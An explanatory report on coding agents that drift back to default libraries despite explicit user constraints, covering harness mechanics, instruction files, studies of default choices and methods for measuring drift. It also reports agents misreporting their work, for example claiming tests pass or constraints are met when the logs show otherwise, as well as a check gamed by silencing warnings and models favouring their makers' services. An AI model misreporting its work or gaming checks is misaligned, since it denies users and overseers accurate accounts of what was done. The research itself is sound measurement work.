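# Why coding agents return to common defaults despite explicit user constraints

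## What does it mean for a coding agent to drift back to a default?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands until it has completed a task. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and context. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two common harnesses. Users give agents constraints, which are explicit instructions on how to do the work, such as which library to use, which style to follow or which files to leave alone. A model's defaults are what it most often does on a given task when nobody constrains it. Agents sometimes break a constraint, and in some of those cases they do the default instead.

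In a hypothetical case, a developer is building a Python program that collects weather records from a web service. At the start of the session, the developer tells the agent to use httpx, a library for sending web requests, for every network call. The agent writes `client.py` with httpx, then a login module, then a module that pages through search results. An hour later, the developer asks for a script that downloads a nightly archive, and the agent begins the new file with `import requests`, which loads an older library that does nearly the same job. The script works and the tests pass. The developer notices only a week later, when a colleague asks why the project needs two libraries for the same purpose.

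The download script is a lapse, a single instance in which the agent broke a constraint that applied. It is also a reversion if the model would have used requests without any instruction. Drift is a rise in the chance of a lapse as a session goes on, and it can't be established from a single session. Suppose the agent has a constant 10% chance of lapsing on each file. Over ten files, it will lapse at least once in about 65% of sessions (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In about 38% of sessions, it will follow the constraint in the first three files and break it in a later one (0.9³ × (1 − 0.9⁷)). Those sessions would look like drift even though the chance of a lapse never rose.

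*Wink* (2026), a paper on recovering from agents' misbehaviour, uses "drift" more broadly. It counts any departure from the user's requirements as "specification drift", which would include one in the agent's first edit.

### How an agent works through a session

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness uses that text to carry out tasks. The harness assembles a prompt from its own instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list a directory. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until a response contains no tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same loop into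 gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the error, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the suite again.

The prompt mostly grows, because each new one begins with the whole of the previous one. When the user sends another message, the prompt still includes the earlier messages and tool calls. The context window limits how much text the model can take into account at once. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and both the prompt and the response count towards it. Several current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, but Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request.

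So in the httpx case, the developer's instruction stays in the prompt word for word until the context window fills. When the agent writes the download script, the model receives the rule just as it did for `client.py`. It also receives everything added since, including directory listings, error messages, and all the code the agent has written.

To avoid retyping the same rules every session, developers put them in an instruction file, a text file in the project that the agent reads at the start. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, maintains the AGENTS.md format, which is ordinary Markdown with no required fields. Claude Code uses its own file, CLAUDE.md, and since September 2026 can also read AGENTS.md. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex loads these files. Once per run, the harness looks in the user's home folder, then in each folder from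 the top of the project down to the working directory, and joins the files it finds into one text with the nearest file last. By default, it stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB, so rules beyond that point never reach the model.

Instructions that do reach the model arrive as messages. Codex labels each message with a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of weight. User instructions get the "user" role, so they rank with what the user types and below the harness's own instructions. Claude Code likewise delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after its system prompt, and Anthropic's *Give Claude context* adds that the harness does not re-read the file from disk on each turn. Anthropic describes the file's contents as "context, not enforced configuration". Nothing in the basic loop compares the agent's edits with the file. A developer who wants that check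 has to add a hook, a script that the harness runs automatically before or after an action and that can block it. Anthropic defines hooks as running at fixed points in the cycle, not at the model's discretion.

When a session nearly fills the context window, the harness compacts it, replacing the earlier part with a summary. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear. Whether an instruction returns after compaction depends on where the developer put it. The harness re-reads the project's top-level CLAUDE.md from disk, but rules for one subfolder or file type drop out until the agent next opens a matching file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also re-reads up to five of the files the agent has worked on, starting with the most recently modified, and a file of more than 5,000 tokens returns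 only as a path. In a big enough project, the agent could therefore lose both the instruction to use httpx and the early files that use it. Codex also replaces the history with a shorter list of items, which currently includes an encrypted item, so a developer can't check whether a rule is still there just by reading the list.

### What developers write in instruction files

Instruction files have spread very fast. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a search of public GitHub projects on November 27, 2026 found 1.4 million files named AGENTS.md, up from about 20,000 in August 2025. The number of projects is smaller because large projects often hold many such files, but 719,000 projects have one at the top level. The same search found 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files. Of the 100 projects with the most stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), 52 had an instruction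 file of some kind, and the Linux kernel was among those that had added one since September.

Those totals include many small personal projects. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) studied only active projects with at least 1,000 stars, 22,854 of them in thirteen programming languages. In October 2026, 26.3% of these had a top-level AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, compared with 59.6% of the 89 projects with over 100,000 stars.

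The median set of instructions is 818 words long, but one project in ten has more than 3,000 words. Roughly half of the statements in a typical set are rules, and the rest describe the project or point to commands and documents. Rules on code conventions appear in 74.4% of projects, on building and delivery in 72.6%, and on the agent's own workflow in 67.3%. Most projects have at least one rule marked as mandatory (80.9%) and at least one prohibition (77.8%), though imperatives without emphasis are the most common form. Almost three quarters of the directives have no stated reason. Zarzycki used language models to sort the statements, and on a sample of 60, a human reader agreed with the models about the subject area only 43–50% of the time, so the breakdown by subject is rough. The counts of projects and words do not depend on that breakdown.

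Many of these rules probably contradict what the agent would do anyway, since a rule that matched the default would mostly waste space. Anthropic advises developers to add a line when the agent makes the same mistake twice, and to record "we use X, not Y" decisions. Its example is a preference for pnpm over npm, two programs that install JavaScript packages. OpenAI's sample file also specifies pnpm. In 44 projects in the census, the development server of Next.js, a web framework, had inserted a block into the instruction files warning the model that the framework's interfaces may differ from its training data.

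### Five failures that look alike

Writing the rule again in capital letters might help the developer in the httpx case, but that depends on what went wrong.

The agent may never have followed the rule. In that case `client.py` uses requests too, and the problem was there from the start and may have nothing to do with the model. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md, so a developer who relies on AGENTS.md and creates a CLAUDE.local.md for private notes unintentionally stops the shared rules from loading. The rule may also have loaded but been too vague to act on, or conflicted with another. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of constraints in agentic coding, sorts violations by whether the agent did not notice the constraint, misunderstood it, gave it up for another goal, or had it overridden by the harness's built-in instructions. The remedy is to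 get the file loaded, reword the rule or resolve the conflict. If the model misread the rule, a reminder halfway through the session would only repeat the same wording.

In the case described, the agent followed the rule for three files and then lapsed. The way the rule was loaded or worded is very unlikely to be the problem, since the same text had worked three times. A remedy has to act when the agent is writing code. It could be a reminder before the next file, or a checker, which is a program outside the model that tests whether the code satisfies the constraint. Splitting the work into shorter sessions would help only if the agent were drifting. At the flat one-in-ten rate, ten files spread over five sessions produce as many lapses on average as ten files in one session.

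The agent replaced httpx with requests, though Python has several other libraries for the purpose. Calling that a reversion to a default requires knowing what the same model writes for the same task when nobody names a library, and incident reports rarely include this. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) recounts a real case in which a user told an agent to keep the existing architecture of a data collection layer and the agent rewrote it. The paper attributes this to the model favouring a different structure, which is plausible, but the incident alone cannot show what the model would have built without the instruction. *ContextCov* (2026), which presents a method for turning instruction files into executable checks, notes that agents also override instructions in favour of patterns common in the surrounding code. If older files in the project already import requests, the agent may just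 be copying them.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, attributes 2.44% of misalignment episodes to a default overriding an explicit constraint. It puts another 36.49% in a residual category for instructions that the agent clearly received but did not follow. Some of these may well be unidentified reversions to a default. A fix is easier to target when the default is known. For example, a one-line check can reject `import requests`, whereas a list of every wrong library would never be complete. Further training might also shift the default, or the developer might decide that httpx is not worth the trouble.

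A lapse can also happen because the agent has lost the rule. Suppose the developer typed the httpx instruction into the chat, and the harness compacted the session before the agent reached the download script. The summary may have kept the task but dropped the library. If so, the model wrote the script without the constraint in its context, and its default was the most likely result. The finished file looks the same whether the agent lost the rule or overrode it, so only the session log can show which happened. Training a model to give instructions more weight doesn't help when the instruction is missing from its context. The remedy is to store the rule somewhere the harness will load it again, such as the top-level CLAUDE.md.

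A single lapse can occur late in the session, return the agent to a default, and result from compaction. These categories overlap but are distinct, so counting late lapses or rules lost to compaction is not the same as counting reversions.

Finally, the agent may follow the rule but write code that does not work. Requests normally follows a redirect, a server's notice that a file has moved, but httpx does so only if the code enables it. An agent that writes httpx calls as if it were using requests could save the redirect notice to disk instead of the archive. A checker that looks for `import requests` would pass this file, but tests would catch the fault. The remedy is better knowledge of httpx, which the agent could get, for instance, by reading its documentation. Emphasizing the constraint would not help, and emphasizing only the tests could do harm, because the agent could pass this test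 by replacing httpx with requests. *ANCHOR* lists breaking a constraint to get a working solution among its causes.

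## What do models choose when nobody tells them what to use?

The httpx case did not show which library the model would use by default for a download script. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models from an earlier generation to write the initial code for a web scraper, a program that collects data from web pages, 100 times each. All 800 responses imported the requests library.

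The eight models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral-7B, all now several generations old. None ran as an agent, and each received a single prompt with no project files. The scraper was one of five projects, and the other four produced similar results. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask and 9% used FastAPI, a newer framework that was growing in popularity faster. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and used FastAPI slightly more often than Flask. Across 525 short Python tasks, no model used more than 39 different external libraries.

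Some of these choices did not suit the task. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model imported NumPy, a library for numerical work, the reference solution did not use it. That figure is somewhat rough, because a reference solution is only one correct answer and the prompt told the models to use some external library, though Twist and colleagues found similar preferences when they loosened that wording.

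The models' choices of programming language are harder to justify. Python unsurprisingly accounted for 90–97% of solutions on general benchmark tasks. The researchers also tested five projects for which Python is a poor fit because speed or control over memory matters. Even there, Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model ever used Rust. Seven of the eight models mostly chose Python for a low-latency trading platform. When the researchers asked the same models to rank languages for each project, the top-ranked language matched the one they used most in only 7 of the 40 cases, so a lack of knowledge about which languages suit a project doesn't explain these choices very well.

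### Why agents look more varied in real projects

Twist and Zhang's *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Across 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project), five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, imported 3,988 different external libraries.

Part of the gap arises because the pull requests cover four programming languages and 1,832 projects, which would involve many libraries even if each choice were completely predictable. But Python alone accounts for 948 libraries, about 25 times as many as any single model used in the earlier study.

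The more important difference is that an agent sees an existing project. Of the pull requests, 5,823 imported an external library but only 345 added a new dependency, so the agents were mostly using what the project already had. Twist and Zhang suggest project context as an explanation, but this can't be tested with pull requests, which don't show what the agent would have written in an empty folder or which libraries the user asked for. There is slight evidence that agents still choose common defaults where the project leaves the choice open. Requests was the most common new Python dependency, added in 24 pull requests, and httpx was not in the top ten.

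A controlled experiment by Zhu, Xu and colleagues, *Precedent or Intent?* (October 2026), supports the context explanation. The researchers built a small web application and asked four agents, two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex, to add an endpoint, an address at which the application answers requests. They looked at six choices that each had two correct answers, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. With all existing endpoints removed, the four agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. When the researchers restored the endpoints, rewritten to use the opposite option, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs.

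In that second stage, the task description told the agents to follow existing conventions, which makes the result less impressive. But Zhu and colleagues also ran the agents in four open-source projects without any such guidance. Among the working solutions that the researchers could classify, the agents matched the neighbouring code in all 945 on how to report an error and in 355 of 417 on whether to wrap the returned data in an outer object.

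The experiment covered coding patterns, not libraries, so applying it to the pull requests is a small extrapolation. It is plausible because switching libraries usually means installing something as well. If the extrapolation holds, the two library studies don't really conflict, because models have narrow defaults that mostly don't show in established projects. An agent's behaviour in an empty folder would then be a poor guide to what it would do by default in a project with years of code.

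### What current agents pick in new projects

Most of the 2026 measurements of current agents come from Amplifying, a company that also sells private benchmarks to software vendors. Its reports contain a lot of advice on getting agents to pick a product, but the methods are fairly open and the raw counts are useful.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", across three Claude models and four small starter projects. None of the requests named a tool. In some categories, the picks were nearly unanimous. GitHub Actions took 94% of the picks for automated testing and delivery, Stripe took 91% for payments, and shadcn/ui took 90% for ready-made interface components. Vercel won every hosting pick in the two web projects written in JavaScript or TypeScript, while Railway took 82% in the Python project.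 PostgreSQL led among databases with 58%. Redux, a long-established library for managing data in web interfaces, never came first.

The most common answer overall was no product at all. In 12% of the picks, Claude Code wrote the feature itself. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeats the same requests with two later models, and the share nearly doubles:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
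|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest training data | Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 |
| Custom code, all categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Custom code, caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Custom code, forms and validation | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |

The products a model picks by default can change even faster, so a list of Claude's defaults from one version can be wrong for the next. Prisma and Drizzle are two libraries that connect JavaScript programs to databases. In the Next.js project, Prisma fell from 79% of Sonnet 4.5's picks to 40% for Opus 4.5 and none for Opus 4.6, and Drizzle took its place. Each percentage is based on at most fifteen answers. Opus 4.8 then went back to Prisma on some requests.

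Even within one model version, a default is often only the most likely of several answers. When Ong and Vikati sent the same request three times, all three runs gave the same answer 73% of the time. Rewording a request changed the leading tool in about a quarter of cases. Context also matters, so the same model may default to the Requests library for a download script and to httpx for a test suite. In one published example, Sonnet 4.5 installed httpx unasked while setting up tests for a FastAPI project.

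Models from different companies often choose the same tools, but far from always. *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5 with two Chinese models, each in its own maker's harness. On English requests, any two of the three chose the same top tool 59–63% of the time, and all three picked Stripe in every payments answer. Claude and Codex differ more sharply on some tools. In tests from March 2026, Claude picked Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, for 63% of the relevant requests, while Codex picked it for 2%.

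Ong and Vikati also asked every question in Chinese. This changed the top pick in 30% of pairs for Claude, 47% for Kimi and 61% for GLM. Language explains only part of this change, because two runs of an identical request already disagreed 21%, 30% and 35% of the time, respectively. The effect of language is mostly sensible, since the Chinese answers often added Chinese services that work better for users in China.

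### Models that favour their makers

In the same comparison, Claude Code recommended Anthropic all 60 times it was asked which company's language model to build on. Kimi and GLM never named their own makers in English, but they did in about half of their Chinese answers. The harness may explain some of this, since each company writes its own instructions for the model. Ong and Vikati could not see those instructions.

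In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) mostly avoided that problem by running models in OpenCode, a harness that none of the model makers own. They chose 20 kinds of task, such as storing files or translating text, for which several cloud companies sell comparable services. For each model, they measured how often it used its maker's services and subtracted the average rate for three models with no tie to any of those companies. The subtraction matters because some services, such as Amazon's storage service, are popular enough that any model might choose them.

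Six of ten models with such a tie favoured the linked company's services in single responses, by up to 18.8 percentage points. All seven of those tested as agents building ten-file projects did the same, and the gap reached 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude models were not tested. Early choices also persisted. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google's share in four later files was 90%, even though the tasks in those files did not depend on the first one. When the researchers supplied a first file that used a chosen company's service, later files largely followed it, and did so more strongly if the company was the model's own maker. A default chosen early in a project can therefore become existing code that the agent follows.

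### The look of generated web pages

The quantitative evidence on visual style is weaker. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), a paper on making generated content more varied, reports that web pages generated by language models tend to share one look and structure. The researchers had a model compare a batch of pages and list the design attributes that could vary. Specifying those attributes led to more varied pages for every model tested, so the models could produce other designs but rarely did so unprompted.

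Anthropic seems to have run into the same problem with its design tool. According to the commentary *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, the tool's built-in instructions list clichés to avoid, including heavy use of gradient backgrounds. The list suggests what the model would tend to produce without it, but not how often.

### Training data or later training?

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text and code. Suppose that 70% of the relevant scripts in that collection import requests and 30% import httpx. A model that learned these proportions exactly would write `import requests` 70% of the time. A sampling setting called temperature (T) raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so values below 1 exaggerate the majority. At T = 0.6, the 70% becomes about 80%. Consistent with this, Twist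 and colleagues noticed that the open models they tested, which had default temperatures of 0.6–0.7, repeated the same libraries more than the closed models, which defaulted to 1.0. The open models differed in other ways too, so temperature may not be the reason.

Developers then train the model further, rewarding answers that people or automatic tests score highly. A common version of this preference training penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. In theory, the best solution multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. If two libraries start out equally likely and Δr is twice β, the split becomes 88% to 12% in favour of the one with the higher reward. This can happen even if the reward isn't meant to judge libraries. The Requests library, for example, could gain just because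 it was installed on the machine that ran the tests.

Either process could produce the same default, so the default alone can't show which one did. The best direct evidence for frequency comes from *BiasBusters* (2025), a paper on how models select tools. *BiasBusters* continued the training of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on text saturated with descriptions of one language-detection service. The model then selected that service substantially more often, but the service never came close to dominating. How closely a tool's description matched the request was a better predictor of selection. Frequency might matter more when a model recalls a library from memory, because it then has no list of descriptions to compare.

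Python's frequency in public code does not seem enough to explain why models choose it so often. Twist and colleagues point out that Python did not lead GitHub in number of contributors until 2024, so models trained on an even sample of public code should choose a wider mix of languages. They suspect that model developers either included extra Python in the training data or later encouraged models to use it. That is a guess, because companies rarely publish what they train on.

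Ong and Vikati attribute the move from Prisma to Drizzle to more recent training data, but Amplifying's later report gives August 2025 as the cutoff for all three models involved. Newer data therefore can't be the main reason, although the mix of data may have differed. Preference training and model size are other possible reasons. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also share a cutoff, and they agreed 95% of the time on whether to write custom code but only 80% on the exact tool. Some of that disagreement is chance, but probably not all of it. When asked which service to use for feature flags, which switch features on and off, Fable 5 chose PostHog all nine times, while Opus 4.8 split its answers among three products.

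The bias that Catal and colleagues measured suggests a cause specific to each company. A service's general popularity should affect all models, and their method subtracts most of that effect. The remaining bias could come from a company's private documents in the training data or from preference training, and they do not claim to know which. A cleaner test would be to give one model the same requests before and after preference training. Both Amplifying and Catal's team compared finished models, which have been through both stages of training.

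### When the default is good enough

If a user types "add payment processing" and the agent picks Stripe, that is probably a good choice. Popular libraries tend to have good documentation and active maintainers, and Twist and colleagues acknowledge that relying on them often makes generated code more reliable. Defaults can also fit the project. When asked to add caching to a small Python service with no database, Fable 5 wrote a short in-memory cache, which spared the user from running a server they did not yet need. It explained that Redis, a separate caching server, could replace the cache once the service ran on several processes.

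Defaults are riskier when the user doesn't realise there was a choice. A beginner may not know that Python is a bad language for a low-latency trading platform, or that the agent's first file has tied the project to one cloud provider. Defaults also fail when the user has a reason the model can't see, such as a company standard or a plan for the next version. The user supplies that reason by writing a constraint. In the httpx case, the model couldn't tell from the request for a download script why a second library was unwelcome.

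## How can drift towards a default be measured?

Measuring drift towards a default requires two sets of sessions, one with the user's constraint and one without it. In an invented example, an agent writes ten network calls per session. Without the constraint, it uses requests for 90% of the calls, urllib (a module that comes with Python) for 5% and httpx for 5%. When the user asks for httpx, the agent uses it for 95% of first calls and 80% of tenth calls. Across the sessions with the constraint, 20 calls don't use httpx, and 17 of those use requests.

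| Quantity | Formula | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate at step t | c(t) = times followed at step t ÷ times the rule applied at step t | 95% at t = 1, 80% at t = 10 |
| No-instruction baseline | b = share of choices that satisfy the rule when nobody gives it | 5% |
| Effect of the instruction | c(t) − b | 90 points, falling to 75 |
| Drift | slope of ln[c(t) ÷ (1 − c(t))] on t | −0.17 per call |
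| Time to first lapse | smallest t at which the agent breaks the rule | median: eighth call |
| Reversion share | lapses that match the default ÷ all lapses | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% |

The baseline matters because an agent can satisfy a rule by accident. If the user had asked for `requests` instead, the agent would have complied 90% of the time without any instruction, so a compliance rate of 95% would have meant that the instruction raised compliance by only 5 percentage points.

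The baseline can also change during a session. Zhu and colleagues found that agents almost always copy the patterns in neighbouring code. By the tenth call, nine files of httpx code might therefore keep the agent on httpx even without the rule. A fairer baseline for that call would be what the agent writes next when the nine files are kept and the rule is deleted. Comparing the call with a fresh session would overstate the rule's effect at that point.

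Drift can be measured as the change in the log odds of compliance per call. The odds of compliance are 19 to 1 at the first call (95 ÷ 5) and 4 to 1 at the tenth (80 ÷ 20). The natural logarithm of the odds falls from 2.944 to 1.386, a drop of 1.558 over nine steps, or about 0.17 per call. Each further call multiplies the odds by about 0.84. Percentage points would mislead near the ends of the scale, since a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of lapses while a fall from 60% to 59% barely changes it. A real study needs the compliance rate at every step, because two points always fit a straight line and can't show whether the decline is steady. McMillan (2026) estimated such a slope in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, using a marker comment that agents never wrote unprompted.

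Users probably care most about the time to first lapse, because one stray import is enough to add a second library. If the log-odds fall in a straight line and the calls are independent, the chance of getting through all ten without a lapse is c(1) × c(2) × … × c(10), or about 30%, and half of the sessions will have lapsed by the eighth call. That median is weak evidence of drift, because a flat 10% chance of lapsing on each call gives a median of seven. A rising hazard would be better evidence, where the hazard is the chance of a lapse at step t among sessions that have had none so far. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety constraints, using a benchmark that adds harmless context of varying lengths.

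The reversion share is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because it has to be compared with the baseline. The 85% in the example is not evidence of an extra pull towards requests, since requests already makes up 90 of every 95 non-httpx choices (94.7%) at baseline. An agent that sometimes acted as if the rule did not exist would use requests in about 19 of 20 lapses. The observed 17 is slightly lower, and chance alone would produce 17 or fewer about 9% of the time. The example therefore fits an agent that occasionally ignores the rule and makes its usual choice. On that reading, it ignores the rule on (1 − c) ÷ (1 − b) of calls, which is 5% at the first call and 21% at the tenth.

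If the baseline had instead been 50% requests, 45% urllib and 5% httpx, requests would make up only 53% of the alternatives to httpx, and 17 of 20 lapses would be far more than expected. There would have to be another cause for the excess, such as older files that already import requests.

### Deciding when a rule applied

Calculating a compliance rate requires counting the occasions when the agent could have broken the rule. A rule about database migrations can't be broken in a session with no migrations, and counting it as followed would reward agents for doing less. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of rule-following by coding agents, leaves such cases out. It also counts a single failure when one missing file causes several dependent rules to fail. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise drops conditional rules that the agent's actions never triggered,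 but notes that an agent could raise its score by avoiding the situations in which a rule applies.

Researchers also have to check that the agent read the rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents follow the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. Agents without a reminder opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) points out that this count omits AGENTS.md, which the harness always loads. When the rule was only in a file the agent didn't open, a low compliance rate mostly measures whether agents look for rules.

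### Programs that check the code

The quickest way to check for drift is to search the code for a text pattern. A search for `import requests` gives the same result every time, but it misses `from requests import get` and flags a comment that says "do not import requests". A syntax-tree check avoids both errors by parsing the code into its grammatical structure and looking only at real import statements. However, it can't parse a file with a syntax error, and a simple version misses a library that the program loads by name while running.

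An import scan lists every library that a project's code loads. Researchers can calculate a reversion share by comparing scans from before and after a session to see which libraries the agent added. A check for httpx alone can't distinguish between requests and urllib. The comparison misses new calls to requests in a file that already imported it, as well as scripts that download files by running the command-line program curl.

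There are many constraints that none of these programs can check. *SWE-IF* (2025) builds its checks from text patterns, syntax trees and linters (programs that flag errors and style problems). According to the paper, these checks do not capture maintainability or good interface design, and they occasionally give wrong results on complex code.

### Judges, reviewers and complaints

For a rule like "avoid over-engineering", researchers usually have another language model read the session and judge whether the agent followed it. How well this works varies a lot. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used scripts to check simple rules and a judge that could inspect the project for the rest. People agreed with the scripts on 92.1% of sampled constraints and with the judge on 92.4%.

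The results for *Harness-IF* are much worse, and a model judge contributes to 86.8% of its verdicts. In an earlier audit with a similar setup, people agreed with the automatic scoring 69% of the time. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the two models agreed on 62.1% of 116 verdicts. Their kappa was 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Under the new judge, one model's pass rate fell by 40 points and two others' rose by 33. These samples are small, but the disagreement makes absolute scores from a single judge hard to trust.

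Even a judge that is 92% accurate can distort measurements of drift. Suppose the judge in the httpx example is wrong 8% of the time, both when the agent complies and when it doesn't. If true compliance fell from 95% to 80%, measured compliance would fall from 87.8% to 75.2%, and the measured slope would be −0.10 per call instead of −0.17. At the first call, the agent would actually have complied in 62% of the apparent lapses. Syntax-tree checks are therefore better for measuring drift where the rule allows them, even though they limit researchers to simpler rules.

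Human reviewers can read a session in context, but they are slow and don't always agree. Testing eleven models on *MTAC-IFBench* produces about 100,000 verdicts on constraints, and Wen and colleagues had people check 400 of them. People are also better at recognising what happened than why. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, two researchers agreed 92% of the time on whether an episode ended in a visible resolution but only 65% of the time on its cause. This is a good reason to define reversion by what the agent wrote, so that reviewers don't have to guess the cause.

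Developers' complaints in session logs show which lapses bothered real users. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* counts an episode only if the developer objected in the conversation, so it misses lapses that developers fixed silently. It would also miss the download script in the httpx case, because the developer noticed the second library only a week later. The language model used to extract complaints sometimes flagged behaviour as a lapse even though the developer had accepted it. A second pass kept only 53.9% of the 29,896 extracted episodes, and reviewers judged 93% of a sample of those kept to be genuine.

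Complaints also can't give a compliance rate, because nobody writes a message each time the agent follows a rule. A rise in complaints late in sessions could just mean that developers review the work at the end.

### Why summaries and passing tests are not enough

Agents usually finish with a summary of what they did, but a claim in it such as "all network calls use httpx" may be false. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found a broken constraint in 27.56% of the episodes in which agents misreported their own work, with agents reporting a developer's condition as met when the log showed otherwise. In the study of contribution rules, some agents wrote "all tests pass" without having run a matching check.

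Some evidence also suggests that misreporting is uncommon. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared what agents changed on disk with what they reported, in small projects that offered a tempting shortcut. Most of the fourteen combinations of model and harness never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done in 12 runs, and the worst two did so twice. However, these runs tested reports of unfinished work, not of forgotten constraints. An agent that has lost track of the httpx rule may write a sincere but wrong summary. The files and command log are better evidence than the summary, and researchers already have them.

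Tests are also a poor substitute, because they often don't examine how a program is written. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build on their own code, mostly checks a program through its external interface, such as its command line or file format, so that correct solutions don't lose marks for their internal structure. The download script in the httpx case would pass such checks. The few checks that inspect source code enforce rules in the instructions, such as which programming language to use.

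A badly written check can miss violations of the rule it targets. An early version of one check in *Multi-step SWE* looked for deprecation warnings, which a program prints when it uses outdated features. A solution could pass by turning off the warnings and leaving the outdated code in place.

Wen and colleagues found that models that are better at following rules also tend to be better at writing working code. But this correlation does not show whether a particular file complies. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 delivered 90.2% of the requested functions but broke at least one constraint in 91.3% of turns.

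### Benchmarks that run over several turns

Earlier benchmarks mostly tested code generation in a chat. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) starts with one constraint and adds more in stages. CodeIF-Bench (2025) averages about eight turns, with one constraint in each. Neither was designed for agents that edit a project and run commands.

MiniMax's *OctoCodingBench* (2026) was designed for agents. *OctoBench*, the accompanying paper, describes 217 tasks with an average of 33 checks each. The checks cover the user's request, the project's instruction files and the harness's own rules. The check success rate is the share of applicable checks that the agent passed, and the instance success rate is the share of tasks in which it passed all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 leads the public leaderboard, with a check success rate of 91.2% and an instance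 success rate of 36.2%. MiniMax's own M2.1 model is second, with an instance success rate of 26.1% (MiniMax, 2026).

The paper gives lower figures, averaging 85.6% of checks and 28.1% of tasks for Opus 4.5 across three model judges, so numbers from the two sources should not be mixed. Opus 4.5's task score ranged from 25.9% to 31.3% depending on the judge, but no model moved by more than one place in the ranking.

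Ding and colleagues also found that most models scored lower in longer sessions, with Opus 4.5 as an exception. The tasks average only 1.11 user messages, so the turns are mostly the agent's own steps. The comparison is between different sessions, and the longer ones may have had harder tasks or triggered more rules, so it does not show that an agent became less likely to follow the same rule as a session went on.

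*MTAC-IFBench* comes closer to answering that question. It has 100 projects with an average of seven user messages, and about 13 constraints apply at each turn. Typical constraints include four-space indentation, exactly four comment lines per file and a backup before every edit. Wen and colleagues told the model that wrote the constraints to choose ones that an agent would probably violate if not told to follow them, but they did not report a measured rate of such violations. They ran all eleven models in Claude Code. The table shows the share of constraints that six of them followed, and the share of turns in which they followed every constraint.

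| Model | Constraints followed, turns 1–2 | Turns 9–10 | All turns | Turns with every constraint followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 80.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 78.6% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 81.3% | 72.2% | 76.5% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.7% | 62.5% | 73.2% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 71.0% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% | 64.7% | 1.9% |

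Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 start within a point of each other and end 18 points apart. Applying the slope formula to the first and last pairs of turns gives about −0.14 per turn for Gemini and −0.05 for Opus.

Part of this decline has causes other than drift. Constraints accumulate over the session, which alone lowers the figures in the last column. With a constant 80% chance of following each rule, an agent would follow all of them 17% of the time with eight rules and 3% with sixteen. The mix of rules also changes, because later turns contain more rules from user messages, including replacements for earlier rules, which are harder for agents to follow than new ones. Only the longer projects reach turns 9 and 10. The fairest comparison is probably for rules in the project's instruction file, which stay the same throughout. Compliance with those rules declined much less.

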